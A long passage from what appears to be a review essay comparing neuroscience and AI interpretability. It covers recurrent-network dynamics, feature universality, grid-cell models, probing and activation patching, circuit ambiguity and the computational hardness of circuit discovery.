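The strongest evidence that the motifs are real parts comes from learning. The researchers trained networks on two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and one that required remembering a direction. They then froze all the weights except those for one new input, which signalled a task that combined the two. The networks learned the combined task about as fast as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly or failed.

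Fixed points are of little help in understanding tasks whose input keeps changing, and a break in the fixed points along one route between two tasks does not prove that the tasks share nothing. Real brains may reuse motifs in this way, but this prediction has to be tested in experiments with animals.

### How much does the task determine?

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks that solve the same task do so in the same way, using 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. If they did, a brain that solves the task would probably do so in that way too. Measured by SVCCA and CKA, the geometry of the activity depended heavily on the network's design. A trained network could resemble an untrained one of the same design more than a trained one of another design.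 So if a network's geometry matches a brain's, the match may reflect a design choice, such as the function its units use, rather than the computation.

The arrangement of fixed points varied much less. For the three-line memory task, networks of every design had eight attractors with saddles between them. However, the comparison left out the under 10% of networks that had an unusual number of fixed points, so it somewhat overstates the agreement.

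On other tasks, the dynamics themselves differ. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained to produce the same rhythms developed different internal structures depending on their starting weights. It also cites a 2024 study by Pals and colleagues in which some networks stored a memory in their rates of activity and others in the timing of an oscillation. By contrast, *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) trained a variety of networks to remember a position on a circle, and all of them developed a surface on which activity moves slowly. A task that requires memory seems to force a network to keep the information somewhere that changes slowly, but networks can do this in different ways.

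### Manifolds in networks without recurrence

The geometric ideas spread further than the fixed points did. All the views of one object, from different angles and distances, produce a cloud of activity patterns called an object manifold. SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky worked out how many such manifolds a linear readout can separate. The capacity is

$\alpha = P/N$

where $P$ is the largest number of manifolds that the readout can usually sort into two arbitrary groups, and $N$ is the number of units. For single points $\alpha$ is 2, so 100 units can handle about 200 points. Manifolds that are larger or spread over more dimensions lower the capacity. In 2020 the same researchers and Uri Cohen found that capacity rises through the layers of trained image networks, as the manifolds shrink and lose dimensions. Chung and others then found a similar trend for parts of speech in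 language models.

Anthropic's most detailed geometric study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in text of fixed width. If the limit is 40 characters and the line has 34, a space and a six-letter word will not fit. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the line's length from them.

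The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could read the count almost perfectly, even though the model doesn't store it along a straight line. A straight line would have to be very long or put neighbouring counts very close together, while a separate dimension for each count would require 150 dimensions. Curving through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts further apart than a short line would, without needing a dimension for each.

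The model stores the line's width on a similar curve. Some attention operations rotate one curve so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger width, which produces a strong signal near the end of the line. Several of these operations, with different offsets, together estimate how many characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by intervention. Removing the six dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break, and replacing the activity with that for a different count changed where the model broke the line. They also made a kind of visual illusion by inserting into ordinary prose the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that record changes to code. The characters interfered with the counting operations and disrupted the line break.

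### Place cells on a line of text

Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve through ten features from a sparse dictionary, each active over a range of counts. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count grows. They compare these features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. They compare the features for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall.

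The resemblance is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Place cells are individual neurons, whereas the ten features are directions across many units. The team reproduced the curve's ripples in a simulation of 100 points packed into six dimensions, where neighbours attracted each other and all other points repelled. Any system that has to fit many ordered values into a few dimensions might produce a similar curve. The comparison has not yet led to a confirmed prediction about brains or models.

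Other groups have looked for the same geometry in models with public weights. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested four ordered quantities, including indentation and bracket nesting depth, in three models. They found curves with features resembling place cells when the model could compute the quantity from the current token alone. Results were messier for quantities that depended on several positions or on meaning. This is a little surprising because Claude has a tidy curve for the number of characters in a line, which also requires combining many tokens to compute. Claude's curve may therefore not be typical. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

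### What a transformer does instead of remembering

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same rule to its own activity, so it makes sense to look for fixed points, where the activity would stop changing. A transformer's layers have different weights, and each processes a token only once, so a transformer has no state that one rule keeps updating and in which fixed points could be found.

Attention also lets a transformer count without a line attractor. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, five attention operations in the first layer estimate the character count well. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average token length, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The model recomputes this estimate at every token, whereas the sentiment networks updated a running total.

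Interpretability researchers therefore still look for a few dimensions that matter and intervene on them, but they have found little use for eigenvalues and attractors in transformers. Those concepts would apply more directly to language models such as Mamba, which, unlike transformers, carry a fixed-size state from one token to the next.

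## Do brains and artificial networks arrive at the same features on their own?

Recurrent networks of different designs, trained on the same memory task, usually developed the same arrangement of fixed points. Interpretability researchers use the term universality for the broader hypothesis that different networks learn the same features, and connect them in the same ways, because the data and the task leave few good alternatives. If so, brains that face similar problems may have the same features too.

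Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made universality one of three "speculative claims" about networks. They explained its importance by comparing it with biology, where researchers can study cells in general because the cells of different species have similar parts. If universality holds, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on each new network. If it doesn't, they would have to start over with every network, and neuroscientists would have little reason to expect a feature found in a network to exist in a brain.

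### Edges and curves

The evidence is strongest for simple visual features. The first layer of an image network trained on natural photographs reliably learns small striped filters, much like those that Olshausen and Field's sparse coding produced. Many training methods produce such filters, which is good evidence of convergence.

Slightly deeper in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. When the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's response faded as the next unit's grew. The weights could also be interpreted, because each detector is excited by simpler curve detectors at matching orientations along the curve and inhibited by those at opposing ones. The researchers then set a curve detector's weights by hand to follow this pattern,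 and it behaved much like the learned version.

Similar units appear in AlexNet and two other designs, and some low-level features also recur in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah says the early layers of CLIP, which learned from captions, contain many of the same features. Neuroscientists believe that brains have curve detectors too.

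Olah and colleagues called their own evidence for universality "anecdotal". One difficulty is that different features can be highly correlated. A detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same photographs, so researchers comparing activations could easily mistake one for the other. To establish universality, they would have to work out what a feature is in each network separately, then check that similar weights produce it.

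### A feature found first in a network

Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test, which was to discover a previously unknown feature in an artificial network and then look for it in an animal. Finding it there, they wrote, would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in one layer of InceptionV1 that respond when one side of the image area they cover has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Their name refers to spatial frequency, a measure of how finely brightness varies across an image, which is high in fur and low in a blurred background. The preceding layers contain one group of units for fine texture and another for coarse texture, and each detector combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement. The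 next layer uses the detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Three other networks have similar units, all about 30% of the way through their layers.

A possible match came from mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, studied how an image can change without greatly reducing a V1 neuron's response. They used an inception loop, in which a network fitted to the neurons' responses designs images to show to the same mouse. For each neuron, they made 20 images that differed as much as possible from one another but were each predicted to produce at least 85% of the response to the image that excites the neuron most.

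For many neurons, the pattern in these images had to stay fixed in one part of the area that the neuron responds to, while a texture in the other part could shift without much loss of response. The researchers confirmed this by showing the images to the mice. Images that combined the fixed patch with a random piece of the right texture produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images, while images of only shifting texture produced 31%.

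The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors comes from a further finding, that about three-quarters of the neurons preferred finer detail in the shifting part. To study this, Ding and colleagues took the outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. Almost all the modelled neurons preferred an image containing a boundary:

| What differed across the preferred boundary | Share of modelled neurons |
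|---|---|
| Fineness of the stripes only | 39.2% |
| Orientation only | 21.6% |
| Both | 38.3% |

However, they ran this test only in the fitted network and did not show the striped birds to mice, so the network's preferences are still predictions about the mouse. These predictions are probably informative, because the network predicted the neurons' responses to its own synthetic images well, with a median correlation of about 0.75.

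The researchers also did not set out to test a prediction from interpretability. Their 2022 conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, describes a search for stimulus changes that leave a neuron's response largely unchanged. The abstract of the 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggests that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract omits that suggestion, and the comparison with high-low frequency detectors appears only in the paper's discussion.

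This history makes the match more credible in one respect, because nobody appears to have adjusted the mouse experiment to produce it. But nobody had defined in advance what would count as a match, and the two kinds of detector differ. The network's detectors draw on units that respond to fine texture in general, whereas the mouse neurons are more selective. Replacing a neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's cut its response to 74%, and replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs cut it to 55%.

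Universality is also a claim about circuits, and there is even less evidence for that part. Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in the MICrONS wiring map. The receiving neuron tended to tolerate more change than the sending neuron, and the difference was slightly larger than in nearby pairs that were not connected. This is consistent with a hierarchy, but it does not show that the mouse combines separate groups of neurons for fine and coarse texture the way InceptionV1 does.

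The mouse study is therefore evidence that the mouse brain has a similar feature, but not yet that it has the same one. A direct test would be to show mice the artificial patterns used on the network, with fine detail on one side and coarse on the other, and rotate the patterns while recording from V1.

### Are whole representations converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, even though one kind processes pictures and the other text. They propose that the models are approaching "a shared statistical model of reality", and name the idea after Plato's theory that ordinary things reflect an ideal reality.

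One of their measures is the overlap between nearest neighbours. Give the vision model a set of pictures and the language model the matching captions. For each item $i$, list the $k$ most similar items according to each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and average the share that appears on both lists:

$\text{overlap} = \dfrac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \dfrac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$

If a picture of a lynx and its caption have three of their ten nearest neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3.

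*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that model size inflates many of the similarity scores used as evidence of convergence. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is biased upward when there are few inputs, and the bias is larger for wider models. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance. With 1,000 inputs and two unrelated sets of 1,000 random units, CKA is about 0.5. The expected overlap between an input's ten nearest neighbours in the two sets is only $10/999$, or about 1%, however many units there are.

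To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the items in one model many times, so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score each time. They counted only the part of the real score that exceeded what shuffling could produce. When a study reported the score for the best pair of layers, they ran the same search on the shuffled data. After this correction, the rise in CKA with model size largely disappeared. Significant neighbour overlap remained, but agreement on local distances did not. For example, two models may agree that a lynx is closest to a bobcat but disagree about how close.

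Researchers dispute this conclusion too. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in more than scale, because neighbour overlap compares which items are close, while CKA compares the strengths of similarities. Different results from the two measures therefore need not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

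Researchers also haven't agreed on what the models are converging towards. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but notes that similarity depends on the test data as well as the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent agreement may be spurious correlation, and recommends studying how each system uses its representations in a task. Models may also agree because they were trained on overlapping parts of the internet.

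*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out a testable prediction of the hypothesis. If scale and competence push models towards a shared representation of reality, and brains have that representation too, then larger and more competent models should fit brain activity better. The encoding results described earlier are not encouraging. The most accurate image networks fit the brain worse, and larger language models may fit it better only because they have more activations. Artificial models may be converging with one another without getting closer to the brain.

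### The grid-cell dispute

Grid cells are the case that should make researchers most cautious. These neurons lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each fires when an animal is at any corner of a lattice of equilateral triangles that covers the room. Within a group of grid cells, called a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another.

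Many neuroscientists think grid cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. If $x_t$ is the position at time $t$ and $v_t$ the velocity, then

$x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t \, \Delta t$

This is a running total like the one on a line attractor, but in two dimensions.

In 2018, two groups reported that recurrent networks trained on navigation tasks developed grid-like units. Andrea Banino led one group at DeepMind, and Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei published the other result in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*. Evolution and gradient descent seemed to have arrived at the same solution independently, which would explain why brains have grid cells.

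Whether a unit counts as a grid cell depends on a grid score. Researchers first make a map of how well the unit's firing pattern matches shifted copies of itself, and then rotate that map. A triangular lattice looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, but not after 30 or 90. If $c_\theta$ is the correlation between the map and a copy turned by $\theta$ degrees, a common version of the score is

$g = \min(c_{60}, c_{120}) - \max(c_{30}, c_{90}, c_{150})$

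A square lattice matches itself after a turn of 90 degrees, so it scores poorly.

Early evidence suggested that the result was fragile. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), despite its title, reported that one navigation network developed triangular grids only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each training update. A higher learning rate produced square grids. When the simulated place cells used in training covered only part of the room, the network still learned its task very well but showed no clear grid.

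In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested the claim on a much larger scale in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Almost all learned path integration, but almost none developed grid-like units unless the researchers chose the training target to produce them. The resulting units also lacked important properties of real grid cells.

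Whether a network developed grids depended mainly on how it had to report its position. Networks that did were usually trained to output the activity of simulated place cells, each most active at one location. Schaeffer and colleagues found that grids appeared when each place cell's activity had a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, a shape made by subtracting a wide Gaussian (a bell curve) from a narrow one. Each cell also had to have a single peak, and the cells' widths had to fall within a narrow range.

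Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, had already developed mathematics that explains why. Any pattern of activity across a room is a sum of waves, and a network with limited capacity does best to represent the strongest waves in its target. For two Gaussians of widths $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, with equal total area, the strength of the wave with frequency $k$ is

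$e^{-\sigma_1^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2 k^2/2}$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and greatest when

$k^2 = \dfrac{2 \ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$

If $\sigma_1$ is 10 centimetres and $\sigma_2^2$ is twice $\sigma_1^2$, the strongest wave repeats every 53 centimetres. When activity cannot be negative, the network favours three such waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 62 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles the spacing. A plain Gaussian is strongest at $k = 0$, so it sets no particular spacing.

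Sorscher's group sees the calculation as an explanation of when and why grids form, while Schaeffer's group sees the same calculation as evidence that the modeller's choice of place cell width largely determines the grid. Neuroscientists already knew what grid cells look like, so modellers could keep adjusting the settings until the expected pattern appeared.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that the conditions under which grids emerge are part of the discovery, so a sweep that mostly covers other conditions should find few grids. They also report that the trained networks fit recorded neurons significantly better than hand-designed models do. This is relevant, but a good fit is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, as the history of encoding models shows. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues replied in *Disentangling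 Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that path integration itself hardly ever produces grids, and that researchers insert them by unrelated means.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that these networks need more than a path integration task to develop grids. The remaining question is whether the brain meets the extra conditions. It certainly meets one, since neurons cannot have negative firing rates. It is much less clear that place cells have rings of inhibition and fields of nearly uniform width, and Schaeffer's objection is stronger on this point.

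Later models give path integration a more specific role. According to the review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), networks trained only to encode position efficiently can develop triangular grids, but the axes of different units' grids don't line up. Adding path integration aligns them, as in a real module, and according to the review, efficient coding and path integration together are sufficient to produce grid cells. But most of these models develop only one module, and none has reproduced the brain's conjunctive grid cells, which respond to direction as well as position. Older, hand-built models use these cells to shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves.

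### Separating convergence from selection

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) shows that a result can seem very robust when only the random starting weights are varied, yet depend heavily on other choices. Every network developed grid-like units, whatever its starting weights. But one change of settings cut the number of grid units from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them, while place-like units survived. The count also depended on the cut-off, with 542 units qualifying as grid-like when the required grid score was lowered from 0.3 to 0.1.

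Researchers who claim convergence need to count failures as well as successes, across settings they had no reason to favour. They should set the cut-off for success beforehand and justify any condition the result depends on with something known about the brain. If they add a condition only because grid patterns appear with it, those patterns are no longer evidence for the theory.

Ruling out shared training data as the reason networks develop the same features requires changing the data. High-low frequency detectors are a good test case because they are particularly useful for finding the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background, which cameras often produce. If networks trained on images that are sharp throughout never developed these detectors, the detectors would be more a product of photography than of vision in general. The mouse evidence is valuable because mice do not learn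 to see from photographs, so shared training images cannot explain what their neurons respond to most strongly.

Researchers can also test whether two systems use a representation in the same way. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), which studies networks that predict the effects of actions, describes model stitching as a rigorous test of this. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connection. If the combined network still works, the second network can use what the first computed. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, though a flexible enough connection could perform part of the computation itself. Researchers cannot stitch a network to a brain, so claims about brains have to rely on predictions made before the brain activity is recorded.

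## Can decoding and ablation reveal a mechanism, even when everything can be measured?

Neuroscientists can record and control only a small part of a brain, and many blame this for how little they understand. If they are right, their standard methods should work well on a system in which researchers can measure and change everything. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried these methods on a computer chip that engineers already understood.

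### The Donkey Kong transistors

The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, accurately enough to simulate the chip running real games. Jonas and Kording treated the transistors as neurons, and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as behaviours. They jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture:

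| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Each of the 186 transistors belongs to a small general-purpose circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and one game happened to need that circuit when the others did not. An experimenter who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that some of these transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording say the pattern would be unlikely to hold for other games.

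Their other analyses produced equally plausible results. Some transistors had neat tuning curves for the brightness of the latest pixel, although those examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another, correctly showed that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A method that reduces activity to a few dimensions found the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real but explain little about how the chip computes.

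The test was harsh in that the simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so it covered only ten seconds of each one starting up. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned far more from lesions if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was carrying out. They add that a better theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence against inferring a part's job from the complicated behaviour that fails without it, but little evidence against lesions in general.

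A chip is also an odd stand-in for a brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing the methods on trained networks instead, because they share more of a brain's basic properties. Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Knowing the answer may bias an analyst towards it, and hand-made test cases contain only the kinds of mechanism people already expect.

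When the correct answer is unknown, Lindsay judges a method by the experiments it leads to. The worst outcome is a result nobody can interpret. A vague intuition is better, and a specific new experiment is better still, but a method succeeds fully only if that experiment confirms what the analysis suggested. For example, a network might recognise handwritten digits in noisy pictures, and an analysis might separate its activity into directions for the digit and for the noise. Researchers can test this by removing the noise directions, which should make the network more accurate. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks beforehand and to publish the failures too.

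Both kinds of test are useful. A wrong account of a mechanism can still make a correct prediction, and testing on a system whose mechanism is known is the surest way to catch such an error.

### Reading out what a system does not use

What neuroscientists call multi-voxel pattern analysis and interpretability researchers call a linear probe is the same procedure. The researcher records many patterns of activity $x$ and labels each one with a property of the stimulus, such as face or house, noun or verb. A program then finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ for which

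$p = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$

best estimates the probability of the first label. Finally, the researcher tests the result on patterns that played no part in the fitting. The program does not need to know whether $x$ holds the responses of voxels or the activations of units. (This version is logistic regression, and both fields also use other linear classifiers.)

In 2001, James Haxby and colleagues made pattern analysis famous in brain imaging. They could tell which kind of object a person was looking at from the pattern of activity across the underside of the visual cortex, even when they left out the voxels that responded most to that kind. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio described linear probes for image networks in 2016. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) says that probing existed long before mechanistic interpretability adopted it. Both fields got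 their classifiers from statistics, so the shared method is not good evidence that one borrowed from the other.

They also ran into the same problem. A property can be decoded from activity that the system never uses to produce its behaviour. *Trading places*, the essay in The Transmitter, illustrates the difference between prediction and cause with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine. The drug can also cause headaches, so headaches might predict which patients will improve. But curing the headaches with a painkiller would not bring the symptoms back.

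Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, collect examples from both fields. Researchers can decode a picture's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of those activity patterns predict how people categorise the picture. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased properties from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy at reading a property was a poor predictor of how much the model depended on that property.

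A probe may also learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed this in 2019 with a control task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed, arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict these labels. The model could not have learned the labels in training, so a probe that does well must have memorised them word by word. Flexible probes, which were small networks, predicted the arbitrary labels nearly as well as they identified parts of speech. Linear probes did much worse on the arbitrary labels but identified parts of speech about as well as the flexible probes did, so their success is better evidence about the model. But even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present in the model.

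### From lesions to patching

To find out whether a system uses some information, researchers have to intervene on the system. Neuroscientists can destroy tissue permanently with a lesion, or silence neurons temporarily with drugs, cooling or light. Interpretability researchers ablate units by fixing their activations at a chosen value. Zero is the simplest choice, but if a unit's activation always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may cause damage because the value is abnormal rather than because information is missing. Many researchers therefore use the unit's average activation, or its activation on another input.

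Activation patching develops this last idea into an experiment with two inputs. Take the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the first prompt again while replacing the activation $a_k$ of one component with its value from the second. If $m$ is how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", then

$\text{effect of component } k = m(\text{first prompt, with } a_k \text{ patched}) - m(\text{first prompt})$

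Suppose patching one component changes the preference from 4 to −3, so that the model now answers "Rome". That component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Patching components that do the same thing for both prompts, perhaps signalling that the answer should be a city, has no effect, so the experiment doesn't detect them. The attribution patching used to find specialised units is a fast approximation of this experiment.

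A well-chosen pair of prompts provides part of what Jonas and Kording lacked, because the two runs can differ in one step of the computation and match in most others. Patching each component in turn identifies those that matter. These components and their connections are the candidates for a circuit.

Determining what each component does is harder. Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to show how silencing a brain region can mislead. When researchers suddenly silence one region of the bird's brain, they disrupt its song at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song soon recovers. The bird can sing without the region, and the sudden silence mainly disturbs other regions that receive its signals. Language models can compensate similarly, and much faster. After researchers ablate one attention operation, later ones sometimes make up part of the loss within the same run, so the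 measured effect understates the ablated operation's normal contribution.

Combining interventions can reveal more than a single intervention. In mice, neurons at the front of the motor cortex stay active between a cue and the movement it calls for. When Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the correct pattern. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. Each side can therefore keep the movement plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

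### Effects in the wrong place

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues rewrote facts in a language model's weights to test whether edits work best at the layers where patching has the strongest effect. The strength of the effect at a layer was almost no help in predicting whether an edit there would succeed. Patching finds a place that the information normally passes through, but an edit can succeed anywhere that lets it override the answer. A year later Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that edits at randomly chosen places could work as well as edits at places picked by a localisation method. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the researcher has found where the model stores something.

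Patching a direction in the space of activity, rather than a whole component, can create an illusion. Consider a network with three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, the second is always zero, and the output is

$y = 2h_2 + h_3$

An input of 1 gives activations of (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1. An input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3) and an output of 3. If we run the network on 1 but patch in the activity from 3 along the diagonal between the first two units, each of those units increases by 1. The activations become (2, 1, 1) and the output is $2 + 1 = 3$, just as it would be if the diagonal carried the input to the output. In normal use, however, only the third unit carries it, because the first has no connection to the output and the second never changes.

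Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2023 and found cases of it in real language models. The risk is particularly high when a program searches for the direction with the largest effect, because the search may combine a unit whose activity varies but has no effect with another that could have an effect but whose activity normally stays constant.

Simplified versions of a network can also mislead. Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets and reduced their activity to a few dimensions or clusters. The simplified models behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of string but diverged from them on new kinds. The essay in The Transmitter points out that neuroscientists simplify neural activity in the same way. A low-dimensional picture of a monkey's neural activity usually comes from one or two tasks, and it may not describe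 the same neurons when the monkey does something else.

### One behaviour, thousands of circuits

Even an exhaustive search may not find a single right answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. They then described the units in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

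They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested two ways of computing exclusive-or and found both, with a total of 159 possible locations in the network. Each location perfectly passed every test that swapped internal states.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since two circuits that differ by one unnecessary connection count as separate explanations. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Larger networks had more explanations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer, at least up to four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks but also perform many more tasks, so it is hard to guess from these results how ambiguous their circuits are.

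Tests on larger models are not reassuring. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained transformers passed to varying degrees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one popular method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says such conflicting accounts of the same behaviour are perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits.

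Some researchers don't mind having several explanations, provided each one predicts what the model will do and helps to control it. Méloux and colleagues recount that the inventors of one method defended it on these grounds when critics said it found illusory directions. This defense is reasonable for someone who only wants to steer a model, but less so for someone who wants to know whether a model is lying, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every test so far may make different ones about the next case.

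### What the hardness proofs leave open

Finding a good circuit can also take too much computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied versions of this problem for simple layered networks. One version is to decide whether some circuit with at most a given number of units produces the same output as the whole network for a particular input. They proved that this is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Circuit discovery also remains hard when the network is shallow, or when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

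These theorems are about computing time, although people often describe the limit as an exponential number of ablation experiments. They apply even to a researcher who can see every weight. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had already argued that cognitive scientists would face a similar difficulty even if every practical obstacle to studying the brain disappeared.

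The proofs concern the worst case, though, and a trained network may be much easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training could produce helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against this. They also show that the single-input version can be translated into a standard logic problem called satisfiability, which is just as hard in the worst case, but existing programs often solve very large examples of it.

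Researchers can also accept a weaker result, and an example adapted from Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, shows what they give up. Suppose a network should output $q$, and has three components that compute $q$, $p$ and $p$, which it combines by exclusive-or. The two copies of $p$ cancel, so the first component would be enough. But removing only one copy of $p$ leaves the other uncancelled and corrupts the output. A program that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three, even though two are unnecessary.

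For a network with 1,000 components, finding a circuit from which no single component can be removed takes at most about a million tests. Finding a working circuit with at least one component known to be essential takes only about ten, while trying every subset would take $2^{1000}$. Many programs for finding circuits remove components one at a time, which helps to explain why their circuits are often useful but rarely minimal. Other programs avoid most of the interventions, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes one whose computation grows only as a power of the model's size. The proofs allow such methods but imply that a fast method cannot always return the best circuit.

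Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a particular circuit is faithful, which brain researchers cannot do. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with the same input, then use a verification program to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount anywhere in a continuous range of inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling often failed this check, sometimes after a tiny change to the input. So far they have done this only for fairly small image networks.

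### Dead salmons in artificial networks

Méloux and colleagues report that probes, sparse autoencoders and other interpretability methods can find apparent structure in networks with random weights, much as a brain scan can show apparent activity in a dead salmon. Maps of which pixels influenced a decision can look just as sensible after the network's weights are randomised. Searches for circuits, and methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm, can also succeed on random networks.

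The remedy begins with a different baseline. Researchers usually compare a probe with guessing, but Méloux and colleagues compare it with the same probe trained on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ of the copies do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

$p = \dfrac{1 + k}{B + 1}$

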